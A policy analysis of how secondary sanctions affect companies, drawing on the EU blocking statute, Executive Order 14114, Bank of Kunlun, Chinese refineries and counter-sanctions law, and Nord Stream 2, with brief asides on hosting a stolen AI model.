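In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company in Paris, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), to keep some trade with Iran going without the banks.

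Suppose a German firm sells €1 million of medical supplies to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian importer buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian grower. Normally, each buyer would send money abroad. With INSTEX, the Italian importer would pay the German firm, and a partner company in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the grower, so no bank would have to send money between Europe and Iran.

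INSTEX needed Iranian exports to balance the European ones, but its founders left out oil, Iran's main export, for fear of American sanctions. They started with food, medicine and medical devices, which the US sanctions already exempted. INSTEX completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth roughly €500,000, in March 2020. In March 2023 its shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to dissolve it and blamed Iran for obstructing it.

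Iran may well have been obstructive, because it had little reason to help with INSTEX, a payment channel that excluded oil. But INSTEX also could not protect the companies that used it. A European exporter could be paid without involving a bank and still lose its American customers if the US government objected to the sale.

### Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland

The most important ruling on the blocking statute came from a dispute over telephone and internet service. Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank with a branch in Germany, bought these services from Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. OFAC put the bank back on the SDN List in November 2018, and that month Telekom Deutschland ended all its contracts with the bank before they expired. It gave no reason and had not asked the Commission for permission. The Deutsche Telekom group made about half of its revenue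 in the United States.

Bank Melli sued, arguing that the blocking statute had made the terminations invalid because German law generally treats a legal act as void if it violates a statutory prohibition. The first court ordered Telekom to continue the service only until the end of the ordinary notice period. The bank appealed, and the higher court in Hamburg asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the statute.

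The Hamburg court worried about Telekom because it thought neither the right to compensation nor the Commission's permissions, which were hard to get, protected a company enough from American penalties, according to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*. In his non-binding advice to the EU court, *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan*, Hogan (2021) called the statute a blunt instrument but thought it required judges to order companies in Telekom's position to keep serving the customer.

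The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2021 and took a softer line. Its summary of the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), sets out three main findings.

First, the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has told the company to do anything. Most companies act on the threat alone, as Telekom apparently did, so a ban that depended on a specific order would hardly ever have applied.

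Second, a customer can rely on the ban in an ordinary civil lawsuit. A company can still end a contract without stating a reason, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying a listed US law, it must prove that it had another motive. The usual German rule would have required Bank Melli to prove Telekom's motive, using documents that only Telekom had.

Third, a court cannot cancel the termination if doing so would have disproportionate effects on the company. It must weigh the purpose of the statute against the probability and size of the company's losses. It may also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission.

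The Court gave no formula. Suppose, for example, that a German hosting company earns €20,000 a year from an Iranian customer and €10 million from American ones. If there is a 5% chance that it would lose all its American business by keeping the Iranian customer, the expected loss is €500,000 a year, or 25 times what the Iranian contract brings in. A judge might well let this company end the contract. A competitor with no American customers would probably have to continue the service.

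The exception therefore helps the companies that the United States can threaten most easily. It is humane to Telekom, which did not choose to be caught between two governments, but it makes the statute least effective against the strongest American pressure. The Court left the decision about Telekom's own losses to the judges in Hamburg.

### The statute after September 2025

UN sanctions on Iran returned on September 27, 2025, after France, Germany and Britain, the founders of INSTEX, triggered a procedure in the UN resolution that had endorsed the nuclear agreement. Two days later the EU restored its own earlier sanctions, according to Crowell & Moring's *The EU and UK Act to Implement the Iran Sanctions Snapback* (2025). The EU sanctions again ban imports of Iranian oil and freeze the assets of Iran's central bank and major commercial banks.

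The blocking statute remained in force, but it now protects much less business. A European refinery that refuses Iranian oil is obeying EU law. EU and US rules now conflict only where the US laws listed in the statute forbid business that the EU still allows. Tehran Bureau's *The EU's Iran-Focused Sanctions Policy Is Dead in the Water* reports that many now dismiss the statute as a farce. The politics have also changed. When the United States announced further measures against Iran in 2026, the EU endorsed them but did not join, according to Euronews' *US claims EU joined new Iran sanctions push* (2026).

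The statute's annex currently covers only US measures on Cuba and Iran, so a European data center could drop a customer because of American sanctions over a stolen AI model without violating the statute. The statute could still matter in other disputes if the Commission added more US laws to the annex.

The Commission has been slow to extend the list even for an institution that European governments strongly support. On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court in The Hague. It had already sanctioned the court's prosecutor and several judges. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to use the blocking statute before a temporary US licence ran out. The EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, gave no clear answer when asked about this in early December, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak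 "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

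## Russia, Executive Order 14114 and banks in third countries

On December 22, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks with sanctions over Russia, much as Congress had done over Iran. The United States, the EU and their partners had restricted exports to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Russia was buying many of the same goods through China, Turkey and other countries. American officials could not inspect every shipment of microchips, but payments for them often went through banks that wanted to keep their dollar business.

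### The terms of the order

The order applies to foreign financial institutions. The definition in the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023) covers banks, insurers, currency exchanges, credit card operators and dealers in jewels. It does not mention data centers, so the Treasury would need another legal basis to sanction one.

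The Treasury can penalise a foreign financial institution for handling a significant transaction for anyone the United States has blocked for working in certain Russian sectors, such as defense, technology and construction. It can also penalise one for handling a significant transaction, or providing any service, involving Russia's military-industrial base. Such activity includes helping to supply Russia, directly or indirectly, with goods on a US list. For example, a bank in Istanbul would be at risk if it processed a large lira payment for listed electronic parts on their way to Russia.

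The 2023 order does not require that a bank knew, or should have known, what it was doing, as the Iran law of 2010 did. In *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump reads the order as covering banks that act "knowingly or unknowingly". Wally Adeyemo, then deputy Treasury secretary, wrote in the month the order was issued that the measures would apply even to unwitting banks, according to the Kyiv Independent. A bank could therefore check a customer carefully, be fooled by a forged invoice and still face sanctions.

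The Treasury can close or restrict the bank's correspondent accounts in the United States, as under the Iran law, or it can block the bank entirely. It does not have to warn the bank first.

OFAC tells foreign banks that they do not risk sanctions for Russia-related transactions that its general licences allow Americans to carry out, such as sales of food and medicine and some civil nuclear work.

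### The June 2024 expansion

The Treasury's list of Russian companies and people supporting the military-industrial base at first had about 1,200 names, according to payments blogger Koning (2024). A foreign bank could still serve other Russians, even blocked ones, if it avoided transactions involving military goods.

On June 12, 2024, OFAC redefined the military-industrial base to include everyone blocked for any reason under the main Russia sanctions order. That added thousands of people and companies, including major Russian banks (Morrison Foerster, 2024).

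Suppose a chain of shops in Moscow pays a Chinese factory for a big order of umbrellas through Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Before June, the factory's bank mainly had to consider whether the shops or the umbrellas created a sanctions risk. Afterwards, Sberbank's involvement was enough to put the factory's bank at risk of US sanctions if the Treasury considered the payment significant.

### Refused payments

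Chinese banks reacted within months of the original order. By May 2024, many of them, including the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), had stopped accepting even yuan payments from Russian firms, according to media reports cited by the Bank of Finland's research institute in *BOFIT Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024). Bank of China's Russian subsidiary stopped handling payments with sanctioned Russian lenders less than two weeks after the June expansion, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. Later that year, bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working* reported that Bank of China had cut its net assets in Russia by about 40% since April.

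Nobody has published good figures on how many payments failed. An anonymous Russian source told The Moscow Times (2024) that about 80% were being returned from China at the end of March, and the Kyiv Independent found the same figure in Russian state-controlled media for mid-2024. Adeyemo reported a significant drop in Russian money flowing to suspected countries, but he was citing internal Treasury data about his own policy.

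Customs data, which are firmer evidence, show that China's exports to Russia were nearly 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, their first fall since the war began. But over the first eight months of 2024, China sold Russia about as much as in the same months of 2023. Russia's imports from all countries fell by about 8% over that period, a decline Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński call relatively modest in *Russia's weak spot*.

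### Trade in controlled goods

Total trade is a poor test of the order because it includes civilian goods as well as military ones. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers only 50 types of war-critical goods, from microchips to machine tools. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so the researchers, at the Kyiv School of Economics, added up what its trading partners reported selling to it. This method undercounts the trade because Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024 and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) publishes none by product.

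India's exports changed most sharply. In 2023 it sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of one group of these goods, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Monthly sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July, Adeyemo reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a letter with a thinly veiled threat. Sales reached $137 million in August, then dropped to $7 million in September.

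Risinger and colleagues attribute the end of the spike mainly to the threat, and to a lesser extent to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade. The timing is plausible if the August shipments were already on order when the letter arrived. But a spike this short could also reflect a few large contracts that ended, which the monthly totals cannot rule out.

Exports from other suppliers followed different trends. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. Thailand's exports of war-critical goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025.

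*The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same kind of displacement and describes American enforcement as a game of whack-a-mole. Turkey's exports of sensitive goods to Russia fell through 2023 and 2024, while exports from India, and later from other countries, rose.

The Turkish decline began before the order, so threats to banks cannot explain all of it. The United States was also blocking trading companies directly. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of shipping records from before the order, found that firms in countries without sanctions had already cut their exports of sanctioned products significantly. There is hardly any evidence on whether the threats changed what Gulf banks did. An earlier Kyiv School of Economics investigation traced about 5% of Russia's war-critical imports in 2023 to the UAE, but customs records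 cannot show how that trade changed afterward without newer product data.

### Higher prices

Russia paid more for the goods it could still get. A Bank of Finland study, reported by Fortune (2025), found that Chinese exporters' prices for sanctioned goods rose 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. Turkish exporters' prices to Russia rose by 25% to 55% relative to the prices of their other exports.

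Most of the extra money seems to have gone to the sellers. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French research centre CEPII, attributes the price increases mainly to bigger profit margins, with transport and insurance adding only about 3%. Exporters who may wait weeks for payment or lose a bank account will ask for higher prices, and Russian buyers with few other suppliers have to pay them.

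Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*, estimate that the premium Russia pays China for these goods reached about 300% in 2025, so Russia paid about four times the normal price. They put the premium across all suppliers below 50% for most of the war. These estimates are hard to reconcile because about three-quarters of the reported goods come from China, but they may compare Russia's prices with different benchmarks.

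None of these studies isolates the effect of the order from that of the export controls that came before it.

### Small banks and netting

Russian importers needed banks that depended less on the US financial system. Some found them among small regional lenders near the Russian-Chinese border, according to a Reuters report cited by The Moscow Times. BOFIT noted that small Chinese banks with no other international business gained market share that spring. Such a bank may have no dollar accounts, and losing any it did have would do it little harm.

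Another method avoids sending most of the money abroad. In January 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent, the Treasury described a network of "regional clearing platforms" in Russia and China that acted as intermediaries between buyers and sellers of sensitive goods. The platforms let traders settle through mutual non-cash payments.

As with INSTEX, importers in each country pay exporters in the same country. If Russian companies owe Chinese ones 10 million yuan and are owed 9 million, only the remaining 1 million has to cross the border, so foreign banks see much less of the money.

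INSTEX had few Iranian exports to work with, but Russia and China trade heavily in both directions. Fortune reported that by late 2025, China was buying 30% of Russia's goods exports and supplying half of its imports.

These workarounds kept trade going but did not restore normal banking. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, complained that payments needed additional intermediary banks, which often rejected them without a detailed explanation, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Trade in the goods closest to the order's target may have been disrupted less than other trade. In the first half of 2025, Chinese exports of machinery and equipment to Russia rose while car exports fell sharply, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 32/2025* (2025). This is weak evidence, because machinery includes many civilian products.

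### Keremet Bank and later sanctions

On January 15, 2025, almost 13 months after Executive Order 14114 was issued, the Treasury blocked Keremet Bank, a mid-sized lender in Kyrgyzstan. The law firm blog CM Trade Law called this the first use of the new authority. OFAC (2025) based the decision on transactions or services involving Russia's military-industrial base, and chose full blocking over the milder option of restricting correspondent accounts.

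The Treasury accused Keremet of working with Russian officials to move money abroad for Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned bank that serves Russia's defence industry. Keremet said it would appeal and was operating normally, according to *Kyrgyz lender Keremet Bank to appeal after being hit with US sanctions*.

On the same day, OFAC blocked 15 entities and one person involved in the clearing platforms. The law firm Willkie (2025) explained that OFAC used older powers to block them for working in Russia's financial sector. The order's section on foreign banks was therefore only one of several ways to act against the payment network.

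Sanctions on a major Chinese bank would have been far more disruptive. The Deccan Herald pointed out that many American companies would have been unable to pay Chinese factories or collect money for their exports. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official, asked the newspaper whether Washington really wanted to strain its relationship with China or the UAE.

After Donald Trump returned to office later that January, new American sanctions on Russia became infrequent and inconsistent, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. A big exception was the administration's October 2025 sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil. FREE Policy Briefs' *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil* explains that these also put the companies' business partners worldwide at risk of secondary sanctions. The threat to banks formally remains, and OFAC updated its guidance for them in June 2026.

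The EU, which had long objected to secondary sanctions, started penalising foreign banks itself. In 2025 it targeted smaller banks that rerouted payments for sanctioned goods, and then foreign banks connected to SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT, according to KSE Institute's *2025 Year End Assessment* (2026). OFAC had warned banks in November 2024 about joining SPFS.

The United States has also copied the order's provision on foreign banks into its Cuba sanctions. An executive order of May 1, 2026, lets the United States sanction foreign banks that handle significant transactions for people blocked under it. CSIS expects this to be harder to enforce because Europe sells Cuba more sensitive goods than China does, and the EU's blocking statute could forbid European firms to comply.

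### Why the large banks moved first

The Treasury had the most reason to avoid punishing the largest Chinese banks, yet those banks pulled back, and small banks with little or nothing to lose in the United States took their customers. Like Telekom Deutschland, the largest banks had far more to lose in the United States than they earned from those customers, so even a small chance of punishment was enough to make them stop.

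The large banks also could not reliably tell harmless Russian customers from dangerous ones, since a lathe can make tractor parts or shell casings. Refusing nearly all of them was cheaper than checking, as it had been after the BNP Paribas case.

ICBC's behaviour in 2024 supports this explanation. It reportedly turned away ordinary yuan payments in the spring. But bne IntelliNews reported that after the United States sanctioned the Moscow Exchange in June, ICBC began handling yuan clearing there under temporary American licences. A large bank seems to have been willing to do Russian business when the United States had explicitly permitted it.

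Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because the border banks faced the same vague rules and accepted the customers anyway. Whether a bank reacted probably depended on what it stood to lose, and the uncertainty made the banks that did react refuse lawful business too.

Small banks and intermediaries can struggle to handle the volume of payments in a war economy. CSIS puts Russia's sensitive imports at several billion dollars a month. A data center running a stolen model might need to collect only a few hundred thousand dollars a month from its customer, which a single small bank could handle.

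## Bank of Kunlun and China's independent refineries

Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese lender, was a precursor to the small banks that took over Russian customers in 2024. The Treasury cut it off from the American financial system in 2012, but it went on handling Iran's oil money for years.

### Bank of Kunlun

The financial arm of China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), a state oil company, controls Kunlun. After Congress passed CISADA in 2010, the Treasury explained the law to more than 120 banks and regulators in over 60 countries, according to OFAC. Kunlun still kept its Iranian customers. It served more than six blocked Iranian banks, according to a copy of the Treasury's announcement, *OFAC Secondary Sanctions Kunlun Bank (China) and Elaf Bank in (Iraq)*. It also made at least one payment for an affiliate of the Revolutionary Guard, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Obama Administration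 Announces New US Sanctions Targeting Iran* (2012).

On July 31, 2012, OFAC barred American banks from holding correspondent accounts for Kunlun and gave them ten days to close any they had. China's exception under the 2012 defense act did not protect Kunlun, because the Treasury had acted under CISADA instead, as the law firm White & Case pointed out.

Kunlun had less reason to change than Elaf, the Iraqi bank sanctioned on the same day, because its Iranian business could run without dollars. Chinese buyers could pay for crude in yuan at Kunlun, and Iran could spend the money on Chinese goods, much as it spent India's oil payments in India. NDTV's *Mystery Bank In Beijing Behind China's Silence On The US-Iran Conflict?* describes this as a payment loop in yuan. The Washington Times (2018) reported that by October 2018 Kunlun was handling an estimated $1.5 billion of Iranian oil purchases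 a month.

According to Reuters' *China's Bank of Kunlun to Stop Receiving Iran Payments* (2018), Kunlun quietly suspended euro payments from Iran in late August 2018, then told clients it would stop taking yuan payments on November 1, just before US oil sanctions returned. Eghtesad Online's *China's Bank of Kunlun Restores Iran Ties* reported that the bank resumed Iranian business that December, but only within the limits of US sanctions. Iranian manufacturers lost their main way of paying Chinese suppliers.

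Kunlun had no American accounts left to lose, so the pressure probably came through its owner, CNPC, which had a much larger international business to protect. *With U.S. Sanctions Looming, China Loosens Trade Ties With Iran* (Blanc, 2018) reported that CNPC and Sinopec, another state oil company, might also stop buying Iranian crude that November.

### Sanctions on the refineries

Most of Iran's oil now goes to independent Chinese refineries, which traders call teapots. They have about a quarter of China's refining capacity and often earn very little or lose money on refining, according to The Star's *China's heavy reliance on Iranian oil imports* (2026).

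Iranian crude helps China's independent refineries because it is cheap. *Where China Gets Its Oil* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) cites a discount of $8 to $10 a barrel against similar oil from Oman. *Rising tensions* (León and Skaug) reports that Shouguang Luqing, a refinery in Shandong province, processed up to 60,000 barrels of Iranian crude a day. At a discount of $9, that volume would save the refinery $540,000 a day, or nearly $200 million a year if it kept up that rate.

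OFAC blocked Luqing in March 2025 and four more refineries by the end of April 2026. OFAC's *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026) says the agency also targeted port terminal operators in Shandong and companies that inspected or moved the oil.

Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian), the largest of the five refineries, can process about 400,000 barrels a day. OFAC blocked it on April 24, 2026. The Treasury accused Hengli of receiving more than five million barrels of Iranian crude from tankers, three of which the Treasury named. Hengli denies ever trading with Iran and says its suppliers guaranteed that their oil did not come from sanctioned sources, according to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026).

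Chinese customs has recorded no Iranian oil since 2022, because sellers relabel it. In 2025 China imported more than twice as much crude labelled Malaysian as Malaysia had produced the year before. The figures below are therefore estimates by Kpler, a ship-tracking firm. They come from Khatinoglu's *Iran's energy trade defies year of US maximum pressure sanctions* (2026), The Maritime Executive's *Iranian Oil Exports to China are Back on the Rise* (2025) and The National's *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (2026).

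| Period | Iranian oil reaching China, million barrels a day | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1.5 | Before the first refinery sanctions |
| 2025 | 1.38 | OFAC starts blocking refineries |
| August 2025 | 1.68 | Recovery after a fall from March to May |
| July and August 2026 | About 0.53 | War and disrupted shipping |

The 2025 sanctions had at most a small effect on the total. S&P Global found that the independent refineries imported 19% more Iranian crude in the first eight months of 2025 than a year earlier. Their imports then dropped by more than half in September, because they had used up their government import quotas.

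The much larger fall in 2026 is not good evidence that sanctions work either. *With US sanctions temporarily lifted, is Iranian crude back on the menu?* (De Kruijf and O'Connor, 2026) found that Iran's exports dropped significantly only when the US Navy blockaded them from mid-April, and started to recover almost as soon as the blockade ended. China's total crude imports also fell 32% in the second quarter, according to EIA. Hengli was listed during this period, so the listing's effect on the trade is impossible to isolate. The United States also allowed sales of Iranian oil under a temporary waiver from June 22 to August 21.

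The sanctions did some harm to Hengli. Its parent company's share price fell by as much as 10%. The wider Hengli group cut the refinery's stake in a Singapore trading company from 100% to 5% and transferred the rest to Chinese local government entities. Under its previous ownership, the trading company would have been blocked too. Some traders doubted that the transfer would be enough to protect it.

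Months after the listing, US officials still described Hengli as one of the largest buyers of sanctioned oil, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil*. Caixin Global's *China Counters US Sanctions on Refineries With Blocking Order* (2026) reports that Hengli has no American assets and settles its trade in yuan.

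### When a firm will comply

A company has reason to obey a secondary sanction if it expects to lose more from exclusion than it earns from the forbidden business. It complies if *p* × *L* > *V*, where *p* is the chance that the United States will exclude it, *L* is the yearly profit it would then lose, and *V* is the yearly profit from the forbidden business.

Suppose two banks each earn $20 million a year from Iranian customers. The first is a global bank that relies on American accounts for most of its income. The second does almost nothing except Iranian business.

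| | Global bank | Dedicated bank |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from Iranian business (*V*) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Profit that depends on US access (*L*) | $5 billion | $1 million |
| Expected loss at a 5% chance of exclusion | $250 million | $50,000 |
| Expected loss if exclusion is certain | $5 billion | $1 million |
| Chance of exclusion above which it complies | 0.4% | None |

The global bank should drop its Iranian customers even if it thinks the Treasury is very unlikely to punish it, whereas certain punishment should not stop the dedicated bank from keeping them.

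The comparison also explains why a sanction can stop working as a threat once the Treasury has imposed it. After July 2012, Kunlun could not lose its correspondent accounts a second time, so *L* was zero for that penalty. The United States could regain leverage only by threatening a different penalty, such as sanctions on Kunlun's owner.

For a refinery like Luqing, *V* may be larger than the discount on its crude. If the refinery would lose money processing oil bought at the normal price, it might have to close if it gave up Iranian crude.

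### Creating a firm to take the punishment

A government can deliberately create something like the dedicated bank by sending the forbidden business to one company with few American ties and letting the country's large banks refuse it. If the United States then punishes that company, it does little harm to the rest of the economy.

China seems to have used Kunlun in this way. Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners* reports that Beijing sent Iranian transactions through Kunlun to shield its most important lenders. The largest state banks have complied in the past with American sanctions on Iran, North Korea and even officials in Hong Kong.

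The arrangement leaves the customers dependent on a single channel. When Kunlun narrowed its business, Bourse & Bazaar's *Policy Change at China's Bank of Kunlun Cuts Sanctions Lifeline* argued that other Chinese commercial banks were unlikely to take the risk and that the Chinese government would therefore have to pick a new state bank.

A government that wanted to run a stolen AI model could similarly use a hosting company with no American customers and no dollar accounts. The company would still need advanced chips. These are harder to get without American technology than a yuan account is, although Huawei has replaced some of its American suppliers.

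### China's blocking rules and anti-sanctions law

China has also tried to deter companies from obeying American sanctions. In January 2021, its Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules that drew on the EU's blocking statute. The rules cover foreign measures, including secondary sanctions, that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries.

A Chinese company affected by such a measure must report it to the ministry within 30 days. If a group of government departments then finds the measure unjustified, the ministry can forbid everyone in China to recognise or obey it. Companies can apply for an exemption, and the ministry should generally decide within 30 days. Companies that obey the measure without an exemption risk a fine, and anyone in China who loses money as a result can sue them.

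The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader. It lets the government freeze the assets of foreigners involved in discriminatory measures against China, ban dealings with them and refuse them entry. It also lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out such measures. Implementing rules from March 2025 specify what kinds of property the government can freeze and how it can penalise firms in China that fail to apply its countermeasures.

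China issued two more regulations in April 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). One creates a "Malicious Entity List" of foreigners who promote improper extraterritorial measures and authorises unannounced inspections. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) adds that serious violations can lead to prosecution under existing criminal law.

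The other April regulation lets the authorities punish anyone who unlawfully collects information about supply chains in China. That same month, OFAC advised banks to gather more information about customers who might be buying Iranian oil. Before asking a refinery where its crude came from, a bank in Shanghai would have to weigh OFAC's advice against the risk of punishment under the Chinese regulation.

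The ministry issued no orders under the blocking rules for five years. Its first, on May 2, 2026, forbade compliance with the US sanctions on the five refineries. The order also binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

An order like this could change the global bank's decision. Suppose the bank puts its chance of exclusion at 1%, for an expected loss of $50 million. Without the order, it would give up the $20 million Iranian business to avoid that loss. But if the order added an expected $40 million in Chinese fines and damages, dropping the customer would cost $60 million, and the bank would do better to keep the business. At a 5% chance of exclusion, the expected loss would be $250 million, and the bank would still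 drop the customer.

Chinese companies have also started to use the courts. In July 2023 Haiyue Energy, a state-controlled company, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American banks, but the banks never completed the transfers. OFAC later blocked the trader as a front for the Revolutionary Guard, and the banks told Haiyue that its money was frozen or had gone to OFAC. In early 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the money plus interest. Both cases were still pending when Morrison Foerster described them. Chinese courts have leverage over American banks through these subsidiaries, much as American prosecutors had leverage over BNP through its New York branch.

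Chinese authorities have also used the April regulation on foreign jurisdiction against Europe. On May 15, 2026, they forbade anyone in China to help an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. Morrison Foerster expects them to concentrate on major international disputes and sensitive sectors such as AI.

### Pressure on lenders, shippers and suppliers

Bloomberg reported that shortly before the blocking order, China's financial regulator had told the biggest banks to pause new yuan loans to the five refineries, but not to call in existing ones. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If it is right, the regulator does not seem to have relied on the order to protect these banks, and was quietly helping them avoid the sanctions while another part of the Chinese government was telling companies to ignore the sanctions.

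The loan pause is the best evidence for the view that even insulated firms remain vulnerable through the companies they do business with. Fortune (2026) noted that private refineries generally depend less on American finance than state refineries do, but that the biggest private ones have close links to state lenders. Those links matter because a refinery needs credit much more than it needs a New York account. China's four largest banks had all lent to Hengli as recently as 2018.

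Some of the refineries may not be so insulated. OFAC says they have paid in dollars and bought American technology. Their insurers, shippers and customers may also have business elsewhere to protect. In early 2025 Shandong Port Group banned sanctioned tankers from its ports, although Iranian crude kept arriving, according to Energy Intelligence's *China's Iranian Crude Imports See Strong Rebound* (2025).

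To put real pressure on the trade, the United States would probably have to punish banks that matter to China's economy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had sent warning letters to two Chinese banks, which he did not name. The Levant Files' *Economic D-Day, Aimed at a Dollar That Is No Longer There* (2026) argues that exclusion from the dollar system is a weak threat because most of the payments are made in yuan through mid-sized banks that hardly use dollars.

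On August 24, the U.S. Treasury announced sanctions on nearly 60 more targets, but none was a Chinese bank suspected of handling Iran's oil money, according to a Reuters report cited in Wang and Qi's *US unveils new sanction intended to strangle Iran's economy* (2026). In October, the Treasury targeted Iran's remaining tankers instead, according to its *Operation Economic Outcast Neutralizes Iranian Regime's Remaining Shadow Fleet Network*.

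## Nord Stream 2 and sanctions on an ally's contractors

In December 2019 the United States halted construction of Nord Stream 2, a nearly finished gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. It did so by threatening to sanction a single contractor, the Swiss-Dutch company Allseas, which was laying the pipe. Unlike Bank of Kunlun, Allseas had valuable business to protect elsewhere, and the pipeline's owner had no replacement ready.

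Nord Stream 2 consists of two parallel pipes about 1,230 km long, with a capacity of 55 billion cubic metres of gas a year. Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, owned it through a Swiss subsidiary, Nord Stream 2 AG. *Germany rejects U.S. sanctions against Nord Stream 2* (Sinha and Talmon, 2021) reports that five European energy companies agreed to finance half the cost.

### Why Allseas was hard to replace

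The crew of a deep-water pipe-laying ship weld steel pipes on board into one continuous string and lower it to the seabed as the ship moves slowly forward. Nord Stream 2's pipes are more than a metre wide. The ship must keep the string under tension, because a pipe that sags too sharply will buckle. The best ships hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters, while others pull themselves along on anchors, which is slower.

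Few companies own pipelaying ships, which are expensive and have few other uses. Euro-Petrole's *Allseas suspends Nord Stream 2 pipelay activities* notes that Allseas designs its own specialised fleet. The company had two vessels on the project. If OFAC had blocked Allseas, any oil company with American staff, banks or investors would have had trouble hiring it again.

### The December 2019 act

Congress authorised sanctions on Russian export pipelines in 2017 but let the president decide whether to use them. The Trump administration then exempted contracts signed before August 2 of that year, including those the five European energy companies had signed in April.

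The Protecting Europe's Energy Security Act (PEESA), which Trump signed on December 20, 2019, made sanctions mandatory unless the president waived them. It covered foreigners who knowingly sold, leased or provided ships to lay pipe for Nord Stream 2 at depths of 100 feet or more, according to U.S. Code's *Sanctions with respect to the development of pipelines in the Russian Federation* (2019). The United States would block such a company's property and refuse visas to its officers and controlling shareholders. The act targeted the one service that Gazprom could not easily buy elsewhere, and did not cover the companies that had financed the pipeline or made the steel.

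A company could escape sanctions if it made good-faith efforts to wind down its work within 30 days. Allseas could not use that time to finish the job, because OFAC guidance quoted by the law firm MassPoint required the ships to stop construction immediately.

Allseas announced that it had stopped work on Nord Stream 2 in a statement dated December 21. Shortly before, Senator Ted Cruz, one of the sanctions act's sponsors, had said that stopping was the company's only "responsible and rational decision", according to his office's *The Administration Needs to Immediately Begin Implementing These Sanctions*. The United States never had to sanction Allseas.

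Denmark was the last country to grant a permit, so Allseas did not start work in Danish waters until the end of November. S&P Global judged that the sanctions would have been irrelevant if Denmark had granted it sooner.

### Insurers, certifiers and Russian ships

Within a week of Allseas's withdrawal, Russia's energy minister said the country could finish the pipeline by itself, as DW's *Russia can finish Nord Stream 2 'by itself'* (2019) reported. The ship expected to do the work, the *Akademik Cherskiy*, was in Nakhodka, on Russia's Pacific coast.

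Congress responded by targeting the services that Russian ships would need. Cruz and Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, proposed a bill in June 2020 to penalise companies that insured the vessels, according to Insurance Journal's *Senators Seek to Expand U.S. Sanctions to Insurance for Russia-Europe Pipeline* (2020). The version that became law in January 2021 also covered ship upgrades and the testing, inspection and certification of the pipeline. Certifiers check that welds and materials meet safety standards, and regulators want that confirmed before they let gas into a pipe.

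At least three European companies reportedly withdrew that month, including a certifier and an insurer, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). The certifier was Norway's DNV GL.

Construction resumed in December 2020 with Russian ships in place of Western contractors. The *Fortuna*, a Russian pipe-laying vessel, was working in the Baltic when the United States sanctioned it in January 2021. The United States eventually sanctioned 25 vessels and entities linked to Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nord Stream 2 Natural Gas Pipeline to Germany Halted* (2022). Many of the ships belonged to Russia's state marine rescue service, which had no Western pipeline business to lose. Gazprom announced in September 2021 that the pipeline was complete.

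### How much time the sanctions cost

Allseas left about 160 km of the 2,460 km of pipe unlaid, according to S&P Global (2020). If it had needed another one to three months, it would have finished between late January and late March 2020. Gazprom finished in September 2021, so the sanctions delayed construction by roughly a year and a half.

Nobody laid any pipe for about a year. The rest of the delay came from the Russian ships, which were slower and took nine months to lay the pipe Allseas had left unfinished. The pandemic and new permits may account for some of this time, but if Allseas had stayed, Gazprom would not have needed the extra months or the Russian ships.

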